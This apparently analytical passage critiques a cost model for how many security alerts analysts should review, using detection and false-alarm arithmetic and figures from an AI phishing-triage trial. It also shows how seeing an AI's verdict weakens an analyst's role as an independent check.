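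Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best share of alerts for analysts to review is between none and all, but their formulas don't support this. Detections and false alarms both change linearly with the share, so if each type of mistake has a fixed cost, reviewing everything or reviewing nothing is always at least as good as any share in between. Compared with no review, full review avoids about 68 false alarms for each additional attack it misses. At Chowdhury and Tanvir's cost ratio of 10 to 1, the SOC should therefore review everything, and at 100 to 1 it should review nothing. Counting analysts' time would change the break-even ratio, but if each review took equally long, one of the extremes would still be at least as good as any share in between. Reviewing only some alerts makes sense if analysts choose which ones, for instance by taking the doubtful alerts and leaving the obvious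 ones to software, but in the model they choose at random.

Now suppose that people also look at events the system did not flag and recover a share s of the missed attacks. With full review, detection becomes:

final detection = flagged share × 0.90 + (1 − flagged share) × s

| Attacks the system flags | Software acts on all alerts | Analysts review all alerts | Analysts also recover half of the missed attacks |
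|---|---|---|---|
| 98.4% | 98.4% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 86% |
| 80% | 80% | 72% | 82% |
| 60% | 60% | 54% | 74% |

At the paper's figures, having analysts look for attacks the system missed barely helps, because even finding all of them would raise detection only to about 90 per cent. Analysts would have to read some 8,400 more events to look for three attacks, and at the same error rate would raise about 420 more false alarms. Human review becomes worthwhile with a weaker system. If analysts find half of the attacks the system misses, their review improves on automatic action when the system flags fewer than about 83 per cent of attacks.

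Microsoft's phishing trial was close to that point, because the agent flagged 80 per cent of attacks. At the trial's error rates, analysts who opened every email would catch 81 per cent of attacks. They would catch only 70 per cent if the agent closed the emails it judged benign without an analyst seeing them.

How many of an AI's errors people catch depends partly on whether they have already seen its answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the general rule that the chance of two checks both failing is the product of their failure rates plus their covariance, which measures how far they fail on the same cases. An analyst who reads the AI's verdict first is no longer an independent check. If an AI misses 20 per cent of attacks, then at the error rates in Microsoft's trial, it and an independent analyst would both miss 3.4 per cent of all attacks (17 per cent of the 20), but this would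 rise to 9.2 per cent (46 per cent of the 20) if the analyst had seen the AI's benign verdict.

The model may also exaggerate the harm that reviewers do, because it treats each alert as a separate attack. The break-in at NCSA set off about 1,100 alerts, and an analyst who dismissed one might well recognise the next. Following up a single alert can also reveal activity that no detector flagged, as it did when P8 searched for other ways out of the network. Aljumaily and colleagues ran their model on invented detectors, with no analysts and no real alerts.

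The model represents the analyst as two fixed error rates and leaves out situation awareness. Those rates probably depend on what the analyst can see and how tired they are. If better information raised the share of real attacks that analysts confirm from 90 to 97 per cent, analysts under full review would wrongly dismiss about six real attacks instead of 20, and false alarms would still fall to 70.
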